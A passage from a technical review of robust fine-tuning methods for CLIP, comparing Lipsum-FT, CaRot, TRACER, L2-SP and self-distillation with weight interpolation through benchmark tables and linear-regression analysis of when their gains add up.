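Here g(x; θ) is the image's vector and h(tₘ) is the vector of random text m, produced by a frozen text encoder. If fine-tuning moves the image vector by Δ, each term in the sum is ⟨Δ, h(tₘ)⟩². Over many texts the average is ΔᵀCΔ, where C is the average of h(t)h(t)ᵀ. Lipsum-FT therefore penalizes movement of the image vector most strongly in the directions where CLIP's text vectors have the largest mean squared components. The class names of one task cover only some of those directions.

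Nam and colleagues arrived at this penalty by measuring the same kind of change in models from several existing methods, using 10,000 random texts. The models whose matches had changed most kept the smallest share of their reference accuracy under shift. This is only a correlation, and any method that stays near the pretrained model should do well on both measures.

CAR-FT also uses the text encoder, but with meaningful texts. It keeps the model's predictions about an image's context, such as whether it is a photo or a sketch, close to the pretrained model's.

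Distillation on masked images compares the fine-tuned and pretrained models on a wider range of images. It replaces patches of a training image with patches from other images, then trains the fine-tuned model to match the pretrained model's features for the altered image. The altered image might show a dog's head on an unrelated background, so the fine-tuned model cannot match those features by relying on the usual link between object and setting.

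DiVE (difference vector equalization) allows the features to move but encourages them to move together. For each training example, it subtracts the pretrained model's feature vector from the fine-tuned model's, and it penalises variation in these differences across examples. If every feature vector moves by the same vector d, the examples keep their relative positions, because (a + d) − (b + d) = a − b.

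CaRot combines several of these ideas. It trains with a contrastive loss like FLYP's and adds a term that keeps the image encoder's final projection matrix close to orthogonal, which stops a few directions from dominating the features. It also uses self-distillation, but its teacher changes during training.

### Why a moving teacher can stop teaching

A fixed teacher always pulls the student back to the pretrained model, even on the new task, where the student ought to become better than its teacher. A teacher that improves along with the student avoids this. CaRot's teacher μₜ is an exponential moving average of the student's weights θₜ, with decay rate r. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, who developed TRACER, argue that such a teacher loses its effect just when the student needs it. Subtracting both sides of the update rule μₜ = rμₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)θₜ from θₜ shows why:

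θₜ − μₜ = r[(θₜ₋₁ − μₜ₋₁) + (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)]

Each step shrinks the existing gap between student and teacher by the factor r and adds only the student's latest change. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward zero by the end of training, so these changes become tiny and the gap closes. Once the teacher gives the same outputs as the student, the distillation penalty is zero, and only the task loss guides the rest of training.

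TRACER's teacher averages the student's whole path and decides each point's weight by its position in the planned training run. If the run has T steps, the student at step k gets a weight proportional to

1/√(τ(1 − τ)), with τ = (k + 0.5)/(T + 1)

This function is high at the start and end of training and low in the middle. By the end, the first and last tenths of the path each have about 20% of the total weight. In an exponential average with r = 0.999 over 25,000 steps, or about ten passes through ImageNet, the last tenth has 92% of the weight and the first tenth has almost none. TRACER can update its average at each step by mixing in the current model weights, so it doesn't need to store the path.

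For example, if the student moves in a straight line at constant speed for the first third of the 25,000 steps and then stops, the exponential teacher ends training less than a millionth of the total distance behind the student. A teacher that averages all steps equally ends 17% of the distance behind. The U-shaped teacher ends 25% behind, so it still pulls the student toward the student's earlier weights.

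Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the gap cannot close in a finite run if the student moves along a line without reversing. The gap is at least the total distance the student moves multiplied by the pretrained weights' share of the average. With the settings above, that share is only about 0.3%, so the guarantee is weak, and most of the gap in the example comes from the other early steps. In an endless run, the share of any early step would shrink to zero, and this teacher too would converge to a student that had settled.

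Measurements on CLIP support this argument. The difference between teacher and student outputs shrank steadily with an exponential teacher but stayed larger and more stable with TRACER's. When Asadollahzadeh and colleagues updated CaRot's teacher at every step, it immediately became almost identical to the student. Methods of this kind avoid the problem by updating the teacher less often, for example every 500 steps. TRACER's accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts stayed between 64.0% and 64.2% whether its teacher changed at every step or only once per pass through the data.

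The rest of TRACER's loss is a contrastive loss like FLYP's plus 0.9 times the sum of four distillation terms:

- The first is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's vectors for each image and each caption.
- Another compares the probabilities with which student and teacher match the images in a batch to its captions.
- A contrastive term trains the student's image vectors to match the teacher's caption vectors, and the student's caption vectors to match the teacher's image vectors.
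- The last compares the teacher's matching probabilities with those that result from pairing one model's images with the other's captions.

The distance between vectors and the comparison of matching probabilities worked best on their own, and all four together worked best overall.

### How the methods compare

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared TRACER with most of these methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The shifts are ImageNet-V2, R, Sketch and A. The last column gives the time for one pass through ImageNet on an H100 GPU, which they measured for only three methods.

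| Method | What it keeps | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | everything | 68.3 | 59.5 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 82.8 | 57.1 | 16 |
| L2-SP | weights | 82.9 | 57.3 | |
| LP-FT | nothing, but trains the last layer first | 82.1 | 59.4 | |
| Static self-distillation | outputs | 82.1 | 59.6 | |
| FLYP | pretraining loss | 82.7 | 60.6 | |
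| Lipsum-FT | matches with random texts | 83.3 | 62.7 | |
| CAR-FT | judgement of context | 83.3 | 63.0 | |
| CaRot | loss, and outputs of a moving teacher | 83.2 | 64.0 | 29 |
| TRACER | loss, and outputs of a moving teacher | 82.8 | 65.5 | 22 |

The methods differ by 8 points under shift but by little more than 1 point on ImageNet. TRACER's advantage comes mostly from the datasets that plain fine-tuning harms most. It was 15 points ahead of plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and 11 ahead on ImageNet-R, but less than 2 ahead on V2. It also beat the zero-shot model on all four.

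Training with TRACER takes about 40% longer than plain fine-tuning, and training with CaRot about 80% longer. Both take longer partly because they run the teacher as well as the student on every batch. CaRot also computes its term on the projection matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the matrix's size.

The moving teachers also reduced overconfidence. Averaged over the five shifts, the gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.18 for FLYP, 0.15 for LP-FT and 0.09 for Lipsum-FT. It was 0.08 for CaRot and 0.07 for TRACER, about the same as for the zero-shot model.

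Runs of the same method differed by only about 0.2 points, but differences in set-up can change results by much more. LP-FT averages 59.4% in this comparison, but 61.3% in the figures that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model and datasets. Their results for plain fine-tuning and L2-SP also match, to the first decimal, those that Nam and colleagues published two years earlier, so these results may not come from new training runs. The ranking of methods within a point or two of each other is therefore uncertain.

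TRACER's lead also depends on the network. On the larger ViT-L/14, it averaged 75.3% across the five shifts, compared with 74.1% for CaRot and 64.1% for plain fine-tuning, though CaRot was 0.7 points better on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, every fine-tuned model scored between 41.6% and 42.7% under shift, and TRACER was level with CaRot and FLYP. The zero-shot ResNet-50 scored 42.5%, so fine-tuning had lost little accuracy that could be recovered.

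How much of the gain comes from the U-shaped teacher is a separate question. Static self-distillation scored almost 6 points less than TRACER, and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher. But TRACER also has four distillation terms and a contrastive loss, which by itself took FLYP to 60.6%. A cleaner test changes only the weighting of the path:

| Weighting of the training path | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
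|---|---|---|
| More on the middle | 83.2 | 62.8 |
| Equal | 83.1 | 63.2 |
| U-shaped, as in TRACER | 82.8 | 64.1 |
| Even more on the two ends | 81.9 | 64.2 |

Replacing equal weights with the U shape raised accuracy under shift by 0.9 points but lowered it by 0.3 on ImageNet. The improvement is modest, and even the equally weighted teacher did better under shift than CaRot, which scored 62.5% on the same five datasets. So most of TRACER's gain must come from its other parts, or from averaging the whole path, whatever the weighting.

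TRACER's accuracy under shift depends little on the strength of its penalty, λ. As λ varied from 0.5 to 5, average accuracy across the five shifts stayed between 63.6% and 64.1%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.1%. So even if λ was chosen using the test results, that could have added little to TRACER's score under shift.

These results differ from those of 2021, when no training-time setting reached the interpolation curve. On the same four shifts, the ViT-B/16 that Wortsman and colleagues interpolated at α = 0.5 averages 64.4%, with 81.7% on ImageNet. Only TRACER is more accurate under shift among the methods in the comparison, and it leads by about 1 point on both measures. However, the plain fine-tuned model in TRACER's comparison was also better than the one Wortsman and colleagues started from, by 1.5 points on ImageNet and 2.2 under shift. TRACER's lead over interpolation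 is smaller than that difference, so it may come from better fine-tuning settings rather than from the method.

### Why keeping outputs may work better than keeping weights

In this comparison, L2-SP recovered almost none of the accuracy lost during fine-tuning, while every method that constrains outputs or features recovered at least 2 points. A likely reason is that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the two networks behave.

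Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output for typical images is 10a + 0.1b. Changing a by 0.1 changes the output by 1, while changing b by 1 changes it by only 0.1. The L2-SP penalty is 0.01 for the change in a and 1 for the change in b, so the nearly harmless change is penalized a hundred times more. A squared penalty on the output change would instead be 1 for a and 0.01 for b. Real networks have millions of weights whose effects differ in this way. A weight penalty strong enough to protect the sensitive weights also blocks useful changes in the others, and a weaker one protects too little.

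A small experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues fits this account. They trained a network to match handwritten digits to captions, then fine-tuned it on coloured digits, where 0 to 4 were nearly always red and 5 to 9 nearly always blue. All the methods learned the new task. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%, a loss of 38 points. L2-SP lost about 14 points, static self-distillation 2, and distillation from a moving teacher 0.1. The experiment gives a single result for each method rather than a trade-off curve, so a stronger weight penalty might have narrowed the gap between L2-SP and the distillation methods.

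Wortsman and colleagues compared interpolation with weight penalties from 10⁻⁸ to 500 and distillation at 21 strengths, but only for CLIP's last layer. Interpolation matched or beat both methods, and the weight penalty was slightly worse than interpolation in most cases. This small difference makes sense, because changing the last layer's weights affects the outputs in a much simpler way than changing weights deep inside the network.

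The evidence on full networks is harder to interpret. L2-SP gained 3.1 points in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more than the 2.5 points static self-distillation gained in TRACER's comparison. Static self-distillation also lost 0.8 points on ImageNet, so part of its advantage over L2-SP may only reflect a stronger penalty. Lipsum-FT gives clearer evidence for keeping outputs, since it beat L2-SP by more than 5 points under shift and was also slightly better on ImageNet.

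An output penalty constrains the model only on the images it sees in training, so two networks can give the same outputs on every photograph in ImageNet and still differ on sketches. This may be why static self-distillation recovered much less than the methods that compare the models in more ways. The two best methods in the table, CaRot and TRACER, also don't rely on outputs alone. Their teachers are averages of weights along the training path, so they already contain a form of the weight averaging that a developer might hope to add afterwards.

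## In theory, do a training penalty and later interpolation do the same work?

In linear regression, the overlap between training methods and later interpolation can be worked out exactly. Self-distillation from the pretrained model is equivalent to weight interpolation. L2-SP, which penalizes distance from the pretrained weights, is a different operation, and interpolating after it helps if the penalty was too weak or if the model must also do well on something other than the data it was tuned for.

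### How far each method moves the weights

Suppose a model's prediction for a feature vector x is the inner product xᵀθ. The columns of the matrix X are the n training inputs, and y holds their labels. Plain fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ₀ and reduces the mean squared error (1/n)‖Xᵀθ − y‖². If many sets of weights fit the data equally well, gradient descent ends at the one closest to θ₀. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar tendency to stay close to the pretrained weights in fine-tuning generally, and uses an L2-SP penalty to make it explicit.

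The change in the weights splits into components along the perpendicular eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and each component evolves independently during training. The data strength of a unit vector v is s = ‖Xᵀv‖². It is large if the training inputs have large components along v, and zero if they have none.

Let m₁ be the distance that plain fine-tuning moves the weights along one direction, and m the distance with an L2-SP penalty of strength λ. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero gives s(m − m₁) + nλm = 0, so

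m = s/(s + nλ) · m₁

With nλ = 1, the weights move 80% of the way to the unpenalised solution in a direction of strength 4, but only 20% of the way in a direction of strength 1/4. Interpolation moves them the same share α of the way in every direction. Using both multiplies the two fractions:

m = α · s/(s + nλ) · m₁

If all directions had the same data strength, every penalty would match some α, and combining the methods would add nothing. When the strengths differ, L2-SP holds back the directions with little data more than the others, which interpolation cannot do.

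None of the methods moves the weights in a direction with no data. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues describe L2-SP as affecting all directions in the weight space, but their formula leaves the weights unchanged in directions without data.

Averaging can reproduce L2-SP exactly, but only by including the whole training path. After t steps of size η, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ of the distance m₁. If the weights after step t get a share (1 − r)rᵗ of the average, with r between 0 and 1, the average covers

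s/(s + (1 − r)/(rη))

of the distance. This is L2-SP with nλ = (1 − r)/(rη). *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) proves a version of this for training on random examples, where the match holds on average. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (2020) extends the idea to other kinds of training and uses a stored path to adjust the penalty after training has ended. These averages give the most weight to the earliest steps, whereas an exponential moving average usually favours the latest ones.

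### Self-distillation is interpolation in a linear model

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues solve a linear version of CLIP fine-tuning. The image encoder is a matrix W that starts at W₀, the text encoder stays fixed, and the columns of Y are the targets that the captions set for the training images. Training minimises ½‖WX − Y‖² plus a penalty, which is (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² for L2-SP and (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖² for static self-distillation. The loss is a sum over the training images, not a mean, so λ is not multiplied by n.

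Let P be the projection onto the directions that occur in the training images, and let W* be the smallest matrix that fits the targets as well as possible. The solutions are then:

- Plain fine-tuning: W_FT = W₀(I − P) + W*
- L2-SP: W_L2 = (YXᵀ + λW₀)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹
- Static self-distillation: W_SD = W₀(I − P/(1+λ)) + W*/(1+λ)

Their theorem does not mention weight interpolation, but a short derivation connects the two. Interpolating between W₀ and the plain fine-tuned solution gives

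(1−α)W₀ + αW_FT = W₀(I − αP) + αW*

This is the self-distillation solution with α = 1/(1+λ), where λ is the distillation strength. Setting λ = 1 therefore gives the same model as plain fine-tuning followed by interpolation at α = 0.5, and λ = 0.25 corresponds to α = 0.8.

Interpolating a self-distilled model only moves it further along the same line. If a developer trains with λ = 0.25 and then interpolates at α = 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the way from the pretrained model to the model fine-tuned without distillation. Distillation with λ = 1.5 would have given the same weights. In this linear model, any result of interpolating after static self-distillation can also be reached by changing λ alone.

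This happens because the task loss and the distillation penalty use the same images. In a direction where the data pull the weights toward the new task with strength s, the penalty pulls them back with strength λs, so s cancels out of the fraction s/(s + λs). If the penalty were computed on other images, with strength z in that direction, the fraction would be s/(s + λz). Setting z = 1 in every direction gives L2-SP, which in a linear model is the same as distillation on inputs that cover all directions equally. Distillation on masked images also uses inputs from outside the training set, so it may not give the same result as interpolation.

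With TRACER's moving teacher, by contrast, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the student converges to W* within the directions of the training data and keeps its pretrained weights outside them. The student therefore converges to W_FT, the plain fine-tuned solution, so after a long enough run, interpolation would help as much as it does after plain fine-tuning. On CLIP, however, TRACER was far more robust than plain fine-tuning, so its benefit must come from something other than this limit, such as the finite length of training or the network's nonlinearity.

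### The same result for penalties on output probabilities

A similar equivalence holds for language models that developers train to earn a high reward while staying close to a starting model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, consider a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If p₀ is the starting model and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, the best possible model is

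p_β(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If we raise the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 − α and the trained model's to the power α, multiply them, and rescale the results to sum to 1, we get a distribution proportional to p₀ · exp(αr/β). This is the best model for a penalty of strength β/α.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and training with β = 1 makes the better one four times as likely as the other. Mixing at α = 0.5 makes it twice as likely, the same result as training with β = 2. Values of α above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

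The result is exact only if training finds the best model among all possible ones and the mixture covers whole answers. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models' scores one token at a time, and the mixed models behaved much like models retrained with the corresponding penalty. Mixing the weights took less compute, because only one model had to run, but it performed worse. In real networks, the equivalence therefore holds better for mixing outputs than for mixing weights.

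### Bias, variance and the right penalty

L2-SP has no such equivalence with interpolation, so whether the two add up depends on what limits the fine-tuned model. In linear regression, its error has two parts. Suppose that, in each direction, the best weights for the new task lie a random distance from the pretrained weights, with mean zero and variance ζ. The labels contain noise of variance σ². Plain fine-tuning then estimates the distance with an error of variance σ²/s, so the estimate is poor in directions with little data. A method that moves a fraction f of the estimated distance has an expected squared error of

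(1−f)²ζ + f²σ²/s

The first term is the bias, the error from not moving far enough. The second is the variance, the error from following noise in the training labels. The pretrained model has only bias, and the plain fine-tuned model has only variance. The sum is smallest at

f = s/(s + σ²/ζ)

L2-SP moves the weights by exactly this fraction in every direction if its penalty λ is set to λ′ = σ²/(nζ). This penalty is stronger when the labels are noisier and weaker when the new task differs more from the old one. Since it already gives the lowest error in each direction, later interpolation can only make the model worse on the new task.

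The table shows this calculation for two directions, with data strengths of 4 and 1/4 and σ² = ζ = 1. Each row uses its best α.

| Method | Share moved, s = 4 | Share moved, s = 1/4 | Error, s = 4 | Error, s = 1/4 | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Fine-tuned, then α = 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
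| Weak penalty, nλ = 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Weak penalty, then α = 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Right penalty, nλ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strong penalty, nλ = 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| Strong penalty, then α = 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Plain fine-tuning does badly because it relies on a very noisy estimate in the direction with little data. Interpolation corrects most of this, reducing the summed error from 4.25 to 1.36, but it also undoes useful change in the other direction. The weak penalty alone does slightly worse than interpolation alone. Combining the two does better than either, but the right penalty without interpolation does even better.

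Interpolation lowers the error by 2.89 after plain fine-tuning and by 0.35 after the weak penalty, but doesn't lower it after the right penalty. An experiment that used only the weak penalty would show a gain from combining the methods, although a better λ would have lowered the error more.

After the strong penalty, the best α is 1.69. Training has moved the weights too little, so the best point lies past the trained weights rather than back toward the pretrained ones.

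L2-SP does better here partly because the expected change has the same variance ζ in both directions. If the variance is instead 1/4 in the direction of strength 4, and 4 in the direction of strength 1/4, the best fraction is one half in both directions, which is interpolation at α = 0.5. Its summed error is 2.13, against 2.22 for the best L2-SP penalty, and adding any penalty to it increases the error. So in linear theory, neither method is always better. The better choice depends on whether the task needs its largest changes where data are plentiful or scarce, which nobody knows in advance for a large network.

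### What Hao and colleagues prove

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove a theorem about combining L2-SP with interpolation, prompted by their experiments with language models. Its main assumptions are:

- Both the old and the new task are linear regressions with many more weights than training examples. The pretrained model is the smallest set of weights that fits the old data exactly.
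- The best weights for the two tasks share a common part and differ by random amounts. For the new task, these amounts have the same variance ζ in every direction.
- The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. The new task uses only some of the weak directions, about as many as there are training examples.
- The label noise σ² and the task difference ζ are of similar size, and both shrink as the number of examples grows. The new data carry enough signal for plain fine-tuning to improve on the pretrained model.

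(The numerical example breaks the last assumption, since its fine-tuned model is worse than the pretrained one. The formulas for the best penalty and the best α do not depend on it.)

Under these conditions, and with high probability when n is large, the theorem establishes three results:

1. For any λ above 0 and up to 2λ′, L2-SP has a lower error on the new task than plain fine-tuning, which in turn has a lower error than the pretrained model.
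2. For the same values of λ, interpolation further reduces the sum of the errors on the old and new tasks, for any α from α*(λ)/2 up to but not including 1.
3. If λ is below λ′, interpolation also reduces the error on the new task alone, for any α from α*(λ) up to but not including 1. This covers plain fine-tuning, where λ = 0.

Hao and colleagues define the threshold α*(λ) by a long matrix formula. Minimising their approximation of the error over α gives the same formula, so the threshold is also the best mixing coefficient for the new task. It can be written as

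α*(λ) = Σ wf / Σ wf · (s + nλ′)/(s + nλ)

where both sums run over the directions, f = s/(s + nλ) is the fraction L2-SP moves, and w is the variance of the test inputs in that direction. At λ = λ′ the last factor is 1 everywhere, so α* = 1 and the penalised model is best left alone. A weaker penalty makes the factor larger than 1 and α* smaller than 1. With a stronger penalty, α* exceeds 1.

Hao and colleagues describe interpolation as more effective than regularisation. For the new task alone, their theorem supports this only if the penalty is weaker than λ′. The theorem compares each penalised model with an interpolated version of itself, not with a model trained at a better λ.

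Their simulations leave the same gap. They used 10,000 weights and 40 or 60 training examples, with a penalty of λ = 0.0001, which gave the lowest error in the range tested. Interpolation gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than the penalised models. But σ² and ζ were equal in these simulations, so λ′ is 1/n, or about 0.02, and the selected penalty was probably more than a hundred times too weak. A second simulation measured error on the new task alone, with λ set to 10⁻⁷ to represent a developer who can tune only within a small range. Interpolation lowered that error, as the theorem predicts for a penalty that is too weak.

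### When the old task also counts

The case for combining the methods is stronger when the model must keep its performance on the old task. The pretrained weights are nearly right for that task, so every movement away from them adds error, whether it reflects the new task or only noise. Moving a fraction f of the estimated distance adds f²(ζ + σ²/s) to the old task's error. Adding this to the error on the new task and minimising the sum gives

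f = ½ · s/(s + σ²/ζ)

This is half the movement that the right penalty allows, so L2-SP at λ′ followed by interpolation at α = 0.5 produces it. No L2-SP penalty can produce these fractions on its own if the data strengths differ between directions. As the data in a direction increases, L2-SP moves the weights almost all the way to the new solution, but the best compromise between the two tasks never goes past halfway. The penalty filters out noise, and interpolation then halves the remaining movement, which the compromise requires even when there is no noise.

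The gain from combining the two methods depends on the data. The table gives the summed error on both tasks for the earlier example and for one with data strengths of 100 and 1.

| Method | s = 4 and 1/4 | s = 100 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 10.50 | 4.02 |
| Penalty that is right for the new task | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best interpolation without a penalty | 1.68 | 1.34 |
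| Best penalty without interpolation | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Penalty that is right for the new task, then α = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

In the first example, a stronger penalty does nearly as well as the combination. In the second, the combination does clearly better, and interpolation alone beats any penalty. There, an L2-SP penalty strong enough to protect the old task in the direction with a lot of data also prevents almost all change in the other direction.

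### When λ was tuned for reference accuracy alone

Developers usually tune λ on held-out reference data, so the value they choose may not be the best one under distribution shift. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) distinguishes the penalty that minimises error on unshifted data from the one that minimises error on shifted data. Whether the two differ depends on the kind of shift.

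In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. Some directions then matter more in the test data than in training. This does not change the best penalty in the linear example, because λ′ already minimises the error in each direction separately. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for ridge regression, which penalises the distance of the weights from zero (L2-SP measures it from θ₀ instead). If the true weights are random with equal variance in every direction, the best penalty depends on the amounts of noise, signal and data but not on how the test inputs vary. With other patterns of weights, a covariate shift can change the best penalty.

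In a regression shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Suppose that the best weights for the shifted data lie only a fraction κ of the way from the pretrained weights to the best weights for the reference data. This might happen if part of what fine-tuning teaches is true only of the reference data, such as a link between an animal and its usual background. The error under shift is then

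(f − κ)²ζ + f²σ²/s

and the best fraction is κ · s/(s + σ²/ζ). This is the right penalty for the reference data followed by interpolation at α = κ.

With κ = 0.5 and data strengths of 4 and 1/4, a developer who tunes the penalty on reference data gets an error of 1.00 on those data and 0.50 under shift. Interpolating at α = 0.5 raises the reference error to 1.25 and lowers the shifted error to 0.25. Without interpolation, the best penalty for the shifted data gives a reference error of 1.28 and a shifted error of 0.27. So most of the gain comes from staying closer to the pretrained model, which a stronger penalty also achieves. Interpolation lets developers do this without retraining, but they still have to choose α without seeing the shifted data.

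Moving back is not always right. If κ is 1, so that only the inputs have changed, interpolating at α = 0.5 only adds error. If κ is greater than 1, fitting the shifted data requires a larger change than fitting the reference data. Patil and colleagues show that the best penalty under a regression shift can be negative, which moves the weights further than fitting the training data alone would. For CLIP, the evidence suggests that κ is below 1, because the best α was smaller under shift than on ImageNet.

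### What linear models leave out

The predicted equivalence between static self-distillation and interpolation does not hold for CLIP when fine-tuning changes the whole network. In separate experiments on ViT-B/16 with similar ImageNet accuracy, interpolation at α = 0.5 scored almost 5 points higher than static self-distillation under distribution shift. The starting point cannot explain this gap, because the plain fine-tuned model was more robust in the self-distillation experiment. When fine-tuning changed only CLIP's last layer, which makes the outputs linear in the weights, the two methods' results were much closer.

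One likely reason for the failure is that a linear model's features never change. Hao and colleagues connect their theory to neural networks by treating the output as linear in the weights near θ₀, with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights taking the place of the input x in linear regression. This approximation is good if fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the gradient stays almost constant, but not if the network's features change substantially. Fine-tuning a linear model also leaves its output unchanged on any input that has nothing in common with the training data. In CLIP, by contrast, Nam and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the image vectors more on shifted data than on reference data.

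A penalty can also lead a network to a different solution. In linear regression, L2-SP only scales the change that plain fine-tuning would have made in each direction. In a network, a penalty early in training can change which features develop later, so the final weights may differ from plain fine-tuning in ways that rescaling its update could not reproduce. Interpolating between the pretrained weights and these new weights follows a different line, where results could be better than either method reaches alone. They could also be worse, because linear mode connectivity, which a linear model has automatically, is not guaranteed for a network.

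Analyzing squared error on a single number also misses one way interpolation can help. An interpolated linear model's prediction always lies between those of the two original models, so if both are too high, its prediction is too. But an averaged classifier can be right where both originals were wrong, as Lin and colleagues found for CLIP. A penalty that reduces noise in the weights does not obviously provide this benefit, so interpolation might still help a network whose penalty is already well tuned.

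## How can one tell whether two gains add up?

In a linear model, interpolating after training with a penalty can help, do no more than a different penalty would, or do harm. Only experiments can show which happens in a real network. Their results depend heavily on which models are compared, because both methods trade accuracy on the reference data against accuracy under shift.

### Three possible outcomes

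Suppose we plot accuracy under shift against accuracy on the reference data. Plain fine-tuning followed by interpolation gives one curve as α varies. A training-time method without interpolation gives another as the strength of its penalty varies. Interpolating the models from the training-time method gives a combined curve. There are three possible outcomes:

- The gains add up if the combined curve lies above both single curves.
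- The methods substitute for each other if the curves coincide, so that either method alone reaches the same results.
- The methods conflict if interpolation lowers the results of the robustly trained model.

Gains can add up in this sense even if the combined gain is less than their sum. Two methods that each gain 5 points alone would qualify if they gained 6 together.

The LoRA model for iWildCam in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* is an example of conflict, because it did worse on both reference and shifted data after interpolation at α = 0.5.

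Whether two gains add up can also depend on the interpolation coefficient α. At α = 0 every interpolated model is the pretrained model, so all the interpolation curves meet there and any lead of one over another disappears. The relevant comparison is the size of the lead at the values of α that a developer would use.

### Why single scores mislead

Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with and without Lipsum-FT, their method that penalises changes in how images match random texts. They then interpolated the weights of each model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The shift columns give the average of their scores on ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch.

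| α | Plain, ImageNet | Plain, shift | Lipsum-FT, ImageNet | Lipsum-FT, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 82.8 | 57.1 | 83.3 | 62.7 |
| 0.9 | 83.2 | 59.3 | 83.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.8 | 83.1 | 61.0 | 82.6 | 63.7 |
| 0.7 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 63.9 |
| 0.6 | 82.1 | 63.1 | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| 0.5 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 63.7 |

Whether Lipsum-FT alone is better under shift than interpolation alone depends on α, so reporting a single α can support either answer. At α = 0.9, the interpolated plain model is 3.4 points behind Lipsum-FT under shift. At α = 0.5, it is 0.8 points ahead but has lost 2.4 points on ImageNet.

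Using the same α for both models doesn't make the comparison fair either. At α = 0.5, the Lipsum-FT model is 0.2 points more accurate than the plain model under shift but 1.3 points less accurate on ImageNet, so combining Lipsum-FT with interpolation looks worse than interpolation alone. But at α = 0.6, it matches the ImageNet accuracy of the plain model at α = 0.5 and is 0.4 points more accurate under shift.

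Wortsman and colleagues use effective robustness to compare models with different reference accuracies, but this measure also depends on a model's position along the curve. For the largest CLIP model, it was highest before fine-tuning and lowest after. A method could therefore raise its effective robustness just by learning less of the new task. Comparing accuracy under shift at equal reference accuracy avoids this problem.

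### Lipsum-FT at equal ImageNet accuracy

Without interpolation, Lipsum-FT is 5.6 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning under distribution shift. When both models are interpolated to about 83% accuracy on ImageNet (α = 0.9 for Lipsum-FT and 0.8 for the plain model), the lead shrinks to 2.4 points (63.3% against 61.0%, with the difference taken before rounding). At 80.9% on ImageNet, the lead is 0.4 points (63.9% against 63.5%).

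The match at 83% is not exact, and a small difference in ImageNet accuracy there can change the comparison under shift. Between α = 0.9 and 0.8, the plain model loses only 0.1 points on ImageNet but gains 1.7 under shift. A straight line between the neighbouring rows gives the plain model 61.4% under shift at 83.0% on ImageNet, which reduces the lead to about 2 points. The same calculation gives a lead of 1.3 points at 82.8% on ImageNet and 0.8 at 82.1%.

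Nam and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods can work independently of Lipsum-FT to improve accuracy under shift. Interpolation raised the Lipsum-FT model's accuracy under shift by up to 1.2 points, but every step lowered its accuracy on ImageNet. After plain fine-tuning, interpolation added 5.1 points under shift without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Lipsum-FT therefore already provides most of the gain from interpolation, but the two gains still add up on ImageNet, in that the combination beats interpolation alone throughout the tested range.

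TPGM, which limits how far each layer may move from its pretrained weights, gives a similar result. A variant called TPGM-C adds a penalty on those limits, and varying the penalty's strength gives a curve. Each cell shows ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy on the four shifts.

| Post-hoc method | After plain fine-tuning | After Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|
| TPGM | 83.0 / 61.8 | 82.8 / 63.5 |
| TPGM-C, strength 0.1 | 82.9 / 62.5 | 82.2 / 63.7 |
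| TPGM-C, strength 0.2 | 82.5 / 62.9 | 81.6 / 63.8 |
| TPGM-C, strength 0.5 | 81.3 / 63.3 | 79.8 / 63.5 |
| TPGM-C, strength 1.0 | 78.8 / 63.1 | 77.2 / 62.7 |

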